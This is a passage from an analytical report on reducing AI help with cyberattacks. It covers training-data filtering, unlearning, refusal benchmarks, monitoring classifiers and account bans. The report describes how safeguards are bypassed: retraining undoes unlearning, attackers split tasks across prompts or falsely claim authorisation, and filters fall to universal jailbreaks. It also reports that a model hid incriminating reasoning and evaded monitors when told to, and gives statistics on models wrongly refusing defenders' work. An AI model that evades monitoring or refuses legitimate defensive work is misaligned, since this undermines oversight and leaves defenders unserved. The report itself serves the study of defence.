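The exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown increases with C. This is encouraging for large models, if the trend continues beyond 1.8 billion parameters. But the filtered model's error still falls as C rises, so a very large filtered model could have a good deal of medical knowledge, even if it is far behind its unfiltered counterpart.

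Rathi and Radford found that the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a developer could use filtering and refusal training together. Earlier work on toxic text, however, found some support for the objection that a model may need to understand a harmful subject to refuse it properly.

It is hard to tell how far developers filter training data for dangerous skills. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data in a recent model's training data, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training.

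### Unlearning, and safeguards meant to survive retraining

Filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training, whereas unlearning starts from a finished model. It needs two sets of examples, one of material to forget and one of material to keep. Further training then makes the model worse on the first set while preserving its performance on the second. Unlearning succeeds if scores on the unwanted subject fall to the level of random guessing and other scores stay the same.

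Circuit breaking, a method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. In simplified form, training minimises

‖h(benign) − h₀(benign)‖ + λ · max(0, cos[h(harmful), h₀(harmful)])

h₀ is the original model's activations on a piece of text, and h is the altered model's. The first term keeps the activations on harmless text close to the originals. The cosine is 1 when two activation patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the second term pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

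Tamper-resistant safeguards add simulated attacks to this training. In latent adversarial training, the developer repeatedly disturbs the model's activations in the way that best brings back the unwanted answer, then trains the model to withstand the disturbance. Other methods simulate an attacker retraining the model. Developers measure success by how much further training the model can undergo before its score on the unwanted subject recovers.

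Circuit breaking worked well as long as the model wasn't trained further. On multiple-choice questions, it suppressed more biology knowledge than filtering did. But when O'Brien and colleagues continued training on general encyclopedia text, the suppression quickly disappeared, with both the standard and adversarial versions of circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is hard to explain unless the knowledge had been in the circuit-broken models all along. A company that trained such a model on its own paperwork could presumably undo the safeguard by accident.

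Rathi and Radford, drawing on studies up to 2026, conclude that current unlearning methods still fail after a few steps of training designed to reverse them. In their medical test, filtering was ten times as robust as a state-of-the-art unlearning method.

The methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using a passage that contained the answer, an effect filtering alone could not produce. No combination of methods held up when the model was both trained further and given such a passage.

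Suppressing the ability may be enough for a model that users can only reach through the developer's servers, since most attackers can't retrain it. Resistance to retraining is still useful evidence. If determined attempts to restore the ability fail, the developer has grounds to claim that the model is unable to help an attacker, as well as that it would refuse.

### Why exploit writing is harder to remove than biology

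O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise facts that a model learns from a small share of its training documents than on general tendencies such as toxicity. For example, if the few papers reporting what one virus experiment found are filtered out, the model has few other places to learn that result.

Writing exploits is mostly a skill, and ordinary programming teaches much of it. To turn a crash into an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, understand how the program uses memory, work out a likely cause of the fault, and change its plan when an attempt fails. A programmer repairing the same crash does nearly all of this. A training-data filter strict enough to remove the skill would have to discard source code, bug reports and discussions of debugging, which would make the model a poor programmer. A narrower filter could remove only attack tutorials, but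 the model would probably keep most of the skill.

The finding that filtered models can use supplied text also matters more in cyber than in biology. Much of the information an attacker's model lacks is in the target. ExploitGym, for example, gives the agent the vulnerable source code. The model can then test an exploit within seconds and find by trial and error some of what its training omitted, whereas the equivalent test in biology needs a laboratory.

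Rathi and Radford's result is the best reason for optimism, because their filter separated medicine from biology even though the two overlap heavily. But they tested knowledge and written answers, and neither filtering experiment tried to remove a model's ability to write exploits while keeping its ability to program.

### Does offensive skill come free with general progress?

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that attack ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, without developers explicitly training for it. AISI connected this trend with GPT-5.5's cyber results, which were similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Similar results from two companies are weak evidence about the cause, because both could have trained on attack tasks.

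Claude Opus 5 is a better test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, released in July, states that the company did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, which is more capable of cyberattacks, all with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
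| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 supports AISI's view. The number of full Firefox exploits rose sixfold within eight weeks, without deliberate cyber training, and Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in open-source software.

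The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 counts against the strongest version of AISI's claim. Anthropic rates the two as comparable on many general tests, yet Opus 5 is clearly worse at turning flaws into working exploits. Anthropic found a substantial gap again in September, when Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on almost every cyber test the company reported. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says Opus 5 lags partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. He may be right, but he also describes the Mythos models as larger, and size could explain some of the gap.

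OpenAI's models give a rough idea of the proportions. Astra scored 12.1 percentage points higher than Sol on ExploitGym, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored another 6.1 points above Astra. The targeted training therefore added about half as much as one new generation of the general model. (OpenAI may have included some cyber training in that generation too, which would make the general contribution smaller.)

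AISI's own tests of Opus 5 found a smaller gap. An early version of the model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in eight of ten attempts, and AISI judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks. These attacks rely on outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so they require patience and planning more than new exploits. Leaving out exploit training may therefore delay the most specialised offensive skills without keeping the rest out of the next good coding model.

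### Anthropic's attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic has gone further than leaving out cyber training. In its April 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It offered this as a partial explanation for why Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber than Mythos Preview, but did not describe the method or say how large the effect was.

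To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model without the reduction and compare the two on both cyber and coding. The nearest public substitute is Opus 4.6, the previous version. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering. Mowshowitz gives the cyber results from the model's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
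|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

A successful selective reduction would look like better coding with flat cyber scores. But Cybench was already too easy to show much, and full Firefox exploits were so rare for both models that the difference means little. Partial success on Firefox nearly doubled, from 22.8% to 45.2%, which a strong reduction would probably have prevented. The attempt may have slowed the growth of offensive skill, but these results don't show that it removed any.

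Whatever the experiment achieved, it did not hold back later models for long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published at the end of May, reports that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards. If the Firefox test stayed comparable, the rate of full exploits rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic has not said whether it repeated the experiment on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

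Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 with filters that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply for verified access. It did not rely on the reduction to make the model safe to release.

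## How reliably do models refuse, and can they tell an attacker from a defender?

Leading models can write exploits, so the help a stranger gets from them depends partly on how reliably they refuse. A model can fail by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender. Many tests count only the first kind of failure, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### Scale AI's test of six models

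In September 2026, Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments, gave six models 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), people wrote all the prompts, and each was single-turn, meaning the model received one message and gave one answer. The prompts covered eight categories of attacker capability, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft, and used 20 adversarial tactics, which are ways to get a model to cooperate when it otherwise might not.

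Another language model judged the answers and recorded a violation when an answer was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed frontier model (a leading model whose developer keeps the parameters private) stayed under 16%. The two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations each.

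This is the best evidence for the alignment view. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate itself, using direct requests, whereas Scale, an outside company, ran this test and also tried to persuade the models to comply. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has more reason to publicise failures than successes. But the good result covers only closed frontier models as of September 2026, and only two of them reached the lowest rate. A model just under the 16% limit would have given a usable answer to nearly one prompt in six.

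Using a model as judge adds some uncertainty. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an earlier test of open-weight models that also used a model as judge, warns that such judgements vary and can produce false positives and false negatives. In Scale's test, false positives must have been rare for the two best models, because a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of their safe answers would have pushed both above 1%. Missed violations are harder to rule out. If the judge overlooked half of them, a true rate of 1.8% would look like 0.9%. The gap between 44% and 1% is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact rate for the best models could easily be off by a factor of two.

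Single-turn prompts also leave out much of what an attacker does. An attacker can respond to a refusal, try again or build on a partial reply. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Attempts on the same model are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Attackers also use models as coding agents. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents and having cyber experts judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

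### Refusing more does not mean judging better

A model could score under 1% on Scale's prompts by refusing nearly every request about security. A tester has to send both dangerous and harmless requests to find out whether the model can distinguish them.

The clearest results of this kind come from biology. *RefusalBench* put identical research prompts to 19 frontier models in May 2026, and the share that they refused ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nine of the models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. A developer looking only at those prompts would think the nine about equally good. But on harmless prompts, *RefusalBench* recorded refusal rates from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's main measure, Youden's J, captures the difference:

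J = (share of dangerous prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or answers everything, and 1 if it judges every request correctly. Calculated from the published rates, Grok 4.20's score is at least 0.92 and Kimi K2.6's is at most 0.09.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that applies a similar idea to several kinds of harm, including offensive cyber. It scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes its scores easier to interpret but leaves out the dual-use requests that are hardest to judge.

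In both projects, it is also hard to tell how many refusals come from training. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally, without any safety classifiers. Scale's comparison probably has the same imbalance, since outsiders can rarely reach closed models except through those services. Some of the gap between 44% and 1% may therefore come from filters rather than training. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which suggests that something between the user and the model produced them, not the model's own reasoning. OpenAI's test of Sol suggests that filters had little effect there, because the completion rate hardly changed without them. The balance between training and filters evidently varies by developer and subject.

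### What the request leaves out

A request often doesn't say what the user intends, whether they have permission, or whether they own the target. When it does, the model usually has only the user's word for it.

A standard result in probability shows how much the wording of a request can reveal:

odds(attacker | request) = odds(attacker) × P(request | attacker) / P(request | defender)

The first term on the right is the odds that someone asking about this subject is an attacker. The fraction is how likely an attacker is to send this particular request, divided by how likely a defender is to send it. If both are equally likely to send it, the fraction is 1 and the request doesn't change the odds.

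Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people asking about a patched flaw is an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as defenders to phrase the request in a certain way. A model that refuses requests phrased that way would turn away about 200 defenders for each attacker it stops. Refusing is worthwhile only if helping one attacker would do over 200 times as much harm as helping one defender would do good. That could be true of working ransomware, but it seems unlikely for an explanation of how a port scanner finds open connections on a network.

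Scale's scoring rules show how much a careful judge can learn from a prompt's wording. Graders first rate what the user asked for from the prompt alone, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent prompt look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to find a target and doesn't have to write the code.

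A developer might ask for a scanner to find weaknesses in her own code, while another user asks for one to use against a named hospital. If the model gives both of them the same working scanner, Scale records a medium finding for the developer's request and a critical one for the other. When the user names a victim, even a description of the method counts as a failure. The stricter grading is reasonable because few defenders ask for help against a named victim. But an attacker can leave out the hospital, claim that the code is his own and aim the scanner later, in which case the model receives the same request from him as from the developer.

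Unlike a chatbot, an agent can examine the target before it decides whether to help. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models did this, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted 20 web-hacking challenges five times. Every challenge was set in government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, where the researchers think an agent should always refuse to attack a live system.

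The models made two kinds of error, refusing harmless tasks and accepting ones they should have refused. When a bare demonstration server appeared to belong to a real organisation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, although the server was harmless. When the same flaws appeared in detailed pages that blended into a real organisation's website, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused, and six of the eight models refused no more than 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%. In 18 of 800 runs, agents did what Jones and colleagues wanted, which was to investigate, recognise a live system and then decline.

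These models are several releases old, and newer ones may investigate more carefully, but that would solve only part of the problem. An agent may be able to find out that a server belongs to a hospital, but it usually can't tell from the server whether the hospital hired the user to test it.

### Jobs that arrive in pieces

Even if a model judged every request correctly in isolation, it could help with an attack if the user split the work into parts. Suppose a developer has the model refuse any request that would complete more than 30% of an attack. An attacker who divides the work into four equal parts can get all of it, because each request covers only 25%. If the developer lowers the limit to 10%, the attacker needs at least ten parts. But the model then refuses a lot of ordinary programming, because reading a file or opening a network connection is also a small part of many attacks.

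Scale's graders score the whole conversation, so if three partial answers add up to a working tool, they treat the model as having supplied the tool. Scoring this way doesn't help when the attacker gets the parts in separate conversations. Connecting them requires monitoring the user's activity across conversations, which refusal training can't provide.

When a model works as an agent, a harmful purpose may become apparent only as the work proceeds. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* tested nine coding agents on about 2,200 examples of cyber misuse in which the harm was mostly implicit. Checking every step caught significantly more of the misuse than relying on the model to refuse the initial prompt, but still missed a non-trivial share. Having the model imagine its actions and their likely consequences before starting achieved a meaningful part of that improvement without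 running anything.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack roughly thirty organisations. Irregular considers the case an example of requests that may each have contributed little but together made up much of an attack.

### What refusals cost defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the opposite error, in which models refuse to help defenders. Their 2,390 examples come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, so the researchers could count every refusal as a mistake. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and identified refusals with a program that searched the answers for typical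 refusal phrases.

| Defensive task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a break-in harder) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All examples | 12.2% |

Claude refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

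The study's analysis suggests that the models refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of attack words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the request's meaning scored 0.827. Refusing requests because of this resemblance is a problem for defenders, because a question about how an attack works closely resembles a question about how to carry it out. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a separate summary of the study, instead attributes the refusals to surface vocabulary.

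The refusal rates are uncertain. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and counted 35% as refusals. The program counted 50%, and it agreed with the researchers on 80% of the responses. Those figures imply that about a third of the responses the program counted as refusals weren't refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. But the program found refusals in only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the checked sample can't have been typical, and across the full dataset the refusals the program missed could offset the ones it wrongly counted.

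The errors may also distort the comparison between tasks. One of the phrases the program treats as a refusal is "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. The malware figure could therefore be too high, whereas a model has less reason to use such phrases when it analyzes logs.

Most surprisingly, models refused students 21.8% of the time when the students mentioned being on the defending team or gave a similar sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the time when they didn't. When the researchers had the refused prompts reworded to remove these signs, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Prompts that contained both attack words and a sign of authorisation were refused 50.0% of the time.

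Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The second explanation would make the behaviour partly reasonable, because if attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, the claim is evidence that the person making it is an attacker.

The evidence for this effect is fairly limited. The published rates imply that fewer than 150 of the 2,390 examples contained a sign of authorisation, and that the 50.0% figure is based on about ten. The rewording test also appears to cover only prompts that the models had already refused, so the refusal rate could fall but not rise. Models don't always answer the same prompt the same way, so some of these prompts might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The researchers would need to resubmit the original prompts as well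 to separate the effect of rewording from the effect of retrying.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a threat-intelligence team, examined prompts that real attackers had sent to AI tools including Claude Code, Gemini and Codex. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Talos happened to find these cases, so they don't show how often such claims succeed in general, but they make it hard to believe that stating authorisation reliably makes models more cautious. Because models can't check whether the permission exists, some may distrust honest defenders while others trust lying attackers.

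Working defenders describe similar trouble with newer models. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that the same request can get a full answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal the next, even for users the developer has vetted. In the article, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says that refusing to write an exploit can obstruct defence. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and researchers can hardly confirm that it is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. They may also need the exploit to check that the patch works.

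Some teams have responded to refusals by running open-weight models on their own machines. Confidentiality is another reason to do so. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability company Crowdfense, says his colleagues look for flaws and build exploits locally so that the material never leaves their systems, because an unreported flaw can be worth millions of dollars.

A refusal probably does the most harm during an attack. In *The safety penalty* (2026), Bianco argues that increasingly restrictive models slow incident response while adversaries work without such limits. Campbell and colleagues add that a person can rephrase a request, whereas an autonomous defensive agent may simply fail and leave a system exposed. Attackers have also tried to provoke refusals. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the security company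 ESET found that a Russia-aligned group had planted text about a forbidden subject in a malicious script, apparently to make AI tools stop analysing it, though this does not show that the tactic worked.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose models without safeguards. This is true of attacks that those models can carry out, but an attacker who needs the skill of the best closed models faces the same refusals as a defender, unless he can get past them. So the net harm from over-refusal depends on how far unrestricted models lag behind the best closed ones and how many defenders the closed ones refuse.

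### Judging the content instead of the stated purpose

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of them at Irregular, propose that models should stop guessing at intent. They describe two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, copy those files and erase the activity logs. Three frontier models refused the version that began with an openly malicious purpose. All three complied with the other version, although the result would have been the same.

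The framework rates a request on five properties and ignores the user's stated reasons:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm that attack could do, including how far it could spread and how easily the victim could reverse it.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would require without the model.
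- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often defenders make such requests.

A model that checks a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes very little to an attack. It contributes meaningfully if it also writes an exploit for each flaw, and it does nearly all the work if it then finds vulnerable systems on the internet and attacks them. The user could state the same purpose for all three requests.

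Developers then choose a rule for turning the ratings into decisions. One deliberately strict example permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under this rule, a model would refuse to help improve the security settings of a company's domain-name system, because the experts rated that request as medium risk. The researchers acknowledge that the rule would block many useful requests, and they give more permissive alternatives without recommending any.

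The framework makes finer distinctions than refusing whole topics does. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same class. The experts judged the Cisco request rarer among legitimate users, more technically demanding and riskier, so a developer could refuse it and still answer the Windows one. Under the framework, a convenient excuse also doesn't change the answer, which would address the behaviour Talos observed if a model could apply the ratings reliably.

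Models shouldn't ignore intent completely, though. A defender has little reason to invent a bad purpose, so a user who says he wants to rob a company has provided useful evidence, and the three models were right to refuse him. If they made a mistake, it was complying with the other version. A better rule might give little weight to reassuring claims, which an attacker has every reason to invent, while still treating incriminating ones as serious evidence.

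The framework also doesn't estimate how often attackers make a request. It estimates only how often legitimate users do, and the probability formula needs both. Linder and colleagues list the frequency of malicious use as a possible addition, and note that the ratio between the two frequencies may matter more than the legitimate frequency alone.

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* names two main limitations of its framework. The first is that experts currently assign the ratings by hand. They sometimes disagree, and an automated system would have to reproduce their judgements for every request. The second is that the framework judges each prompt in isolation, so it does not solve the problem of attackers splitting a job across several prompts. No one has yet measured how a model trained on the framework would behave, so any reduction in wrongful refusals remains a prediction.

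Even with perfect ratings, the security team and the criminal would get the same answer when they ask for the same exploit. The framework can help a developer decide whether that exploit does more good than harm across everyone who asks for it, but it can't tell the two users apart. Linder and colleagues suggest giving more permissive access to people who verify their identity, and Campbell wants authorisation to reach the model through the surrounding system instead of as a claim in the prompt. Identity checks could show who is asking, but an authorised test also needs a record of which systems the owner has agreed to let that person attack.

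## What do filters, monitoring and account bans add, and what have they caught?

A security team and a criminal may send the same request, but their other requests will probably differ. Monitoring can use that difference because it isn't limited to one exchange. A developer can check an answer while the model is still writing it, compare it with the rest of the conversation, and review the account's other requests.

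### From a single answer to a whole account

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained separate activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, because activation patterns differ from model to model. It has not published their design. The simplest classifier of this kind takes the model's activations at one point in the answer, a long list of numbers h, and computes a score

s = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the model is producing harmful content and low otherwise. The system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Calculating the score takes very little computing power compared with running the model, so the check can run throughout the answer.

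OpenAI also uses these fast classifiers to decide which conversations go to the slower second-stage model, which sorts responses into a taxonomy of threats. A flag from any one classifier is enough, so adding a classifier can only increase the number of conversations sent to the second stage.

OpenAI tested the whole system on difficult examples from real traffic, past investigations and synthetic conversations. Recall, the share of high-risk cases that the system flagged, was 94.8% in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity, so the system missed about one in five of the cyber cases. It probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use, because the test set overrepresented borderline cases. But OpenAI did not publish the corresponding false-alarm rate, which matters because a system that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

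False alarms matter most when a developer is deciding whom to ban. Suppose that one cyber user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that the system flags 80.6% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's (the 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are invented). If each user sends one request, about 12 honest users are flagged for every attacker who is. If each user sends two, attackers with two flags outnumber honest users with two by more than six to one. In practice, a second flag is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because many of the honest users flagged once will be security researchers, whose next request is likely to be flagged too.

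OpenAI bases account enforcement on accumulated evidence. When an account passes a set risk threshold, an automated system, and in some cases a person, may review it more closely. OpenAI calls enforcement a coarse tool because it also catches some defenders' accounts.

For Astra, OpenAI gave the systems that monitor high-risk users more context from across conversations, which should help against attackers who split a job into separate chats. But Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try.

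### Ten times more activity blocked

OpenAI claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. This is good evidence that the filters are much stricter, but they may not stop ten times as many attacks, because "potentially harmful" activity includes dual-use work. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter settings cause trouble for harmless users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

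Much of the increase probably comes from checking more conversations and blocking a wider range of work, rather than from catching a larger share of attacks. If the earlier safeguards stopped more than a tenth of attackers' requests, that share can't have risen tenfold, because it would exceed 100%. OpenAI also found that its second-stage model performed about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5.

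For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers send 160 requests. The old filter blocks 100 requests, 80 of them from attackers, and the new one blocks 1,000, 130 of them from attackers. The new filter blocks ten times as much activity and stops 81% of the attackers' requests, up from 50%, but it also blocks 870 honest requests, up from 20. OpenAI's claim is equally compatible with this example and with a filter that makes hardly any mistakes.

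One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests is better evidence of what the filters add. OpenAI used an automated search to find a universal jailbreak, then tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, jailbroken Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, it succeeded on none.

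OpenAI's comparison of Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber didn't measure how a model that doesn't refuse performs behind the public filters. This result comes close to that measurement, and here the filters prevented most of the harm by themselves. However, the final zero applies only to an attack that OpenAI had already studied, and the UK's AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

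### One model in two versions

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's system card, the two have the same weights (the model's learned parameters), but the safeguards around them differ. This makes the pair a cleaner comparison than Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, where OpenAI changed the model itself.

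When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting Fable's answers to train a rival model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable can also be set to refuse such requests.

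Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable in that refusing mode, and Fable made no progress on any of them. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, wrote full Firefox exploits in 221 of 250 trials. The filters therefore account for the entire difference on undisguised offensive work. Nobody tried to evade them in the Fable tests, so the result doesn't apply to a determined attacker.

In OpenAI's completion test, by contrast, Sol's trained refusals stopped 98% of requests and the filters added almost nothing. The results probably differ because OpenAI sent direct requests for offensive work, whereas Anthropic used capability tests, many of which Sol also completes when its filters are off. Filters may therefore add most when the work looks legitimate enough for the model to accept.

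Passing a flagged request to Opus 4.8 still gives the user an answer, which is better for a defender than a refusal. It also limits the help an attacker can get from that request to what Opus 4.8 can do. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 wrote a tenth as many full Firefox exploits as Mythos 5.

In Anthropic's early data, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. That is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology, so a security professional would trigger them far more often. The figure also doesn't show how many of the affected sessions were harmless.

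To monitor across requests, the developer also has to store them. For Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it needs the data to find attacks spread across many requests and to reduce false alarms.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off both models. The US government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

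A reported weakness in the safeguards seems to explain the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Press coverage such as The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also relies on Anthropic for the government's reasoning.

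Anthropic argued that the bypass did not justify a recall. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a commercial reason to play down the bypass. It reports that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new filters and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

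The dispute was partly about what counts as a failure. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A small breach may therefore unlock only requests within that margin, and Anthropic says the Amazon finding was a breach of this kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious. To an outsider, all three look like a model doing something its filters should have stopped.

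Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How much a ban can help

Someone who gets a refusal, or runs into a filter, can try again. A ban limits the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

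1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With its filters on, Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests. If each attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Banning the account after 10 attempts cuts that to about 14%, but a second account raises it to 26%, and ten accounts bring it back to 78%. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get another account.

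It is unrealistic to assume that attempts are independent, because some requests are more likely to be answered than others. Suppose the system never answers 90% of the requests an attacker might choose, and answers each of the others 15% of the time. The average success rate is still 1.5%, but an attacker who picks one request at random and sends it 100 times now has only about a 10% chance of success. A ban after 10 attempts reduces this only to 8%, because a request that can succeed usually does so within the first 10 attempts.

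An attacker who learns from each refusal instead does better on later attempts, so an early ban prevents more of his successes, unless he takes what he has learned to a new account. The calculation also assumes that the developer notices him by the tenth attempt, but detection could take much longer if he works slowly and mixes his requests with ordinary programming.

Monitoring is more likely to catch an attacker who needs many harmful answers than one who needs a single answer. If it missed each harmful step 19.4% of the time, as OpenAI's did on its difficult cyber examples, and the misses were independent, it would miss three in a row only 0.7% of the time. Independence is doubtful here too, because a disguise that hides the first step will probably hide the next.

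### The espionage campaign of 2025

The Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 kept up such a disguise through much of a real attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

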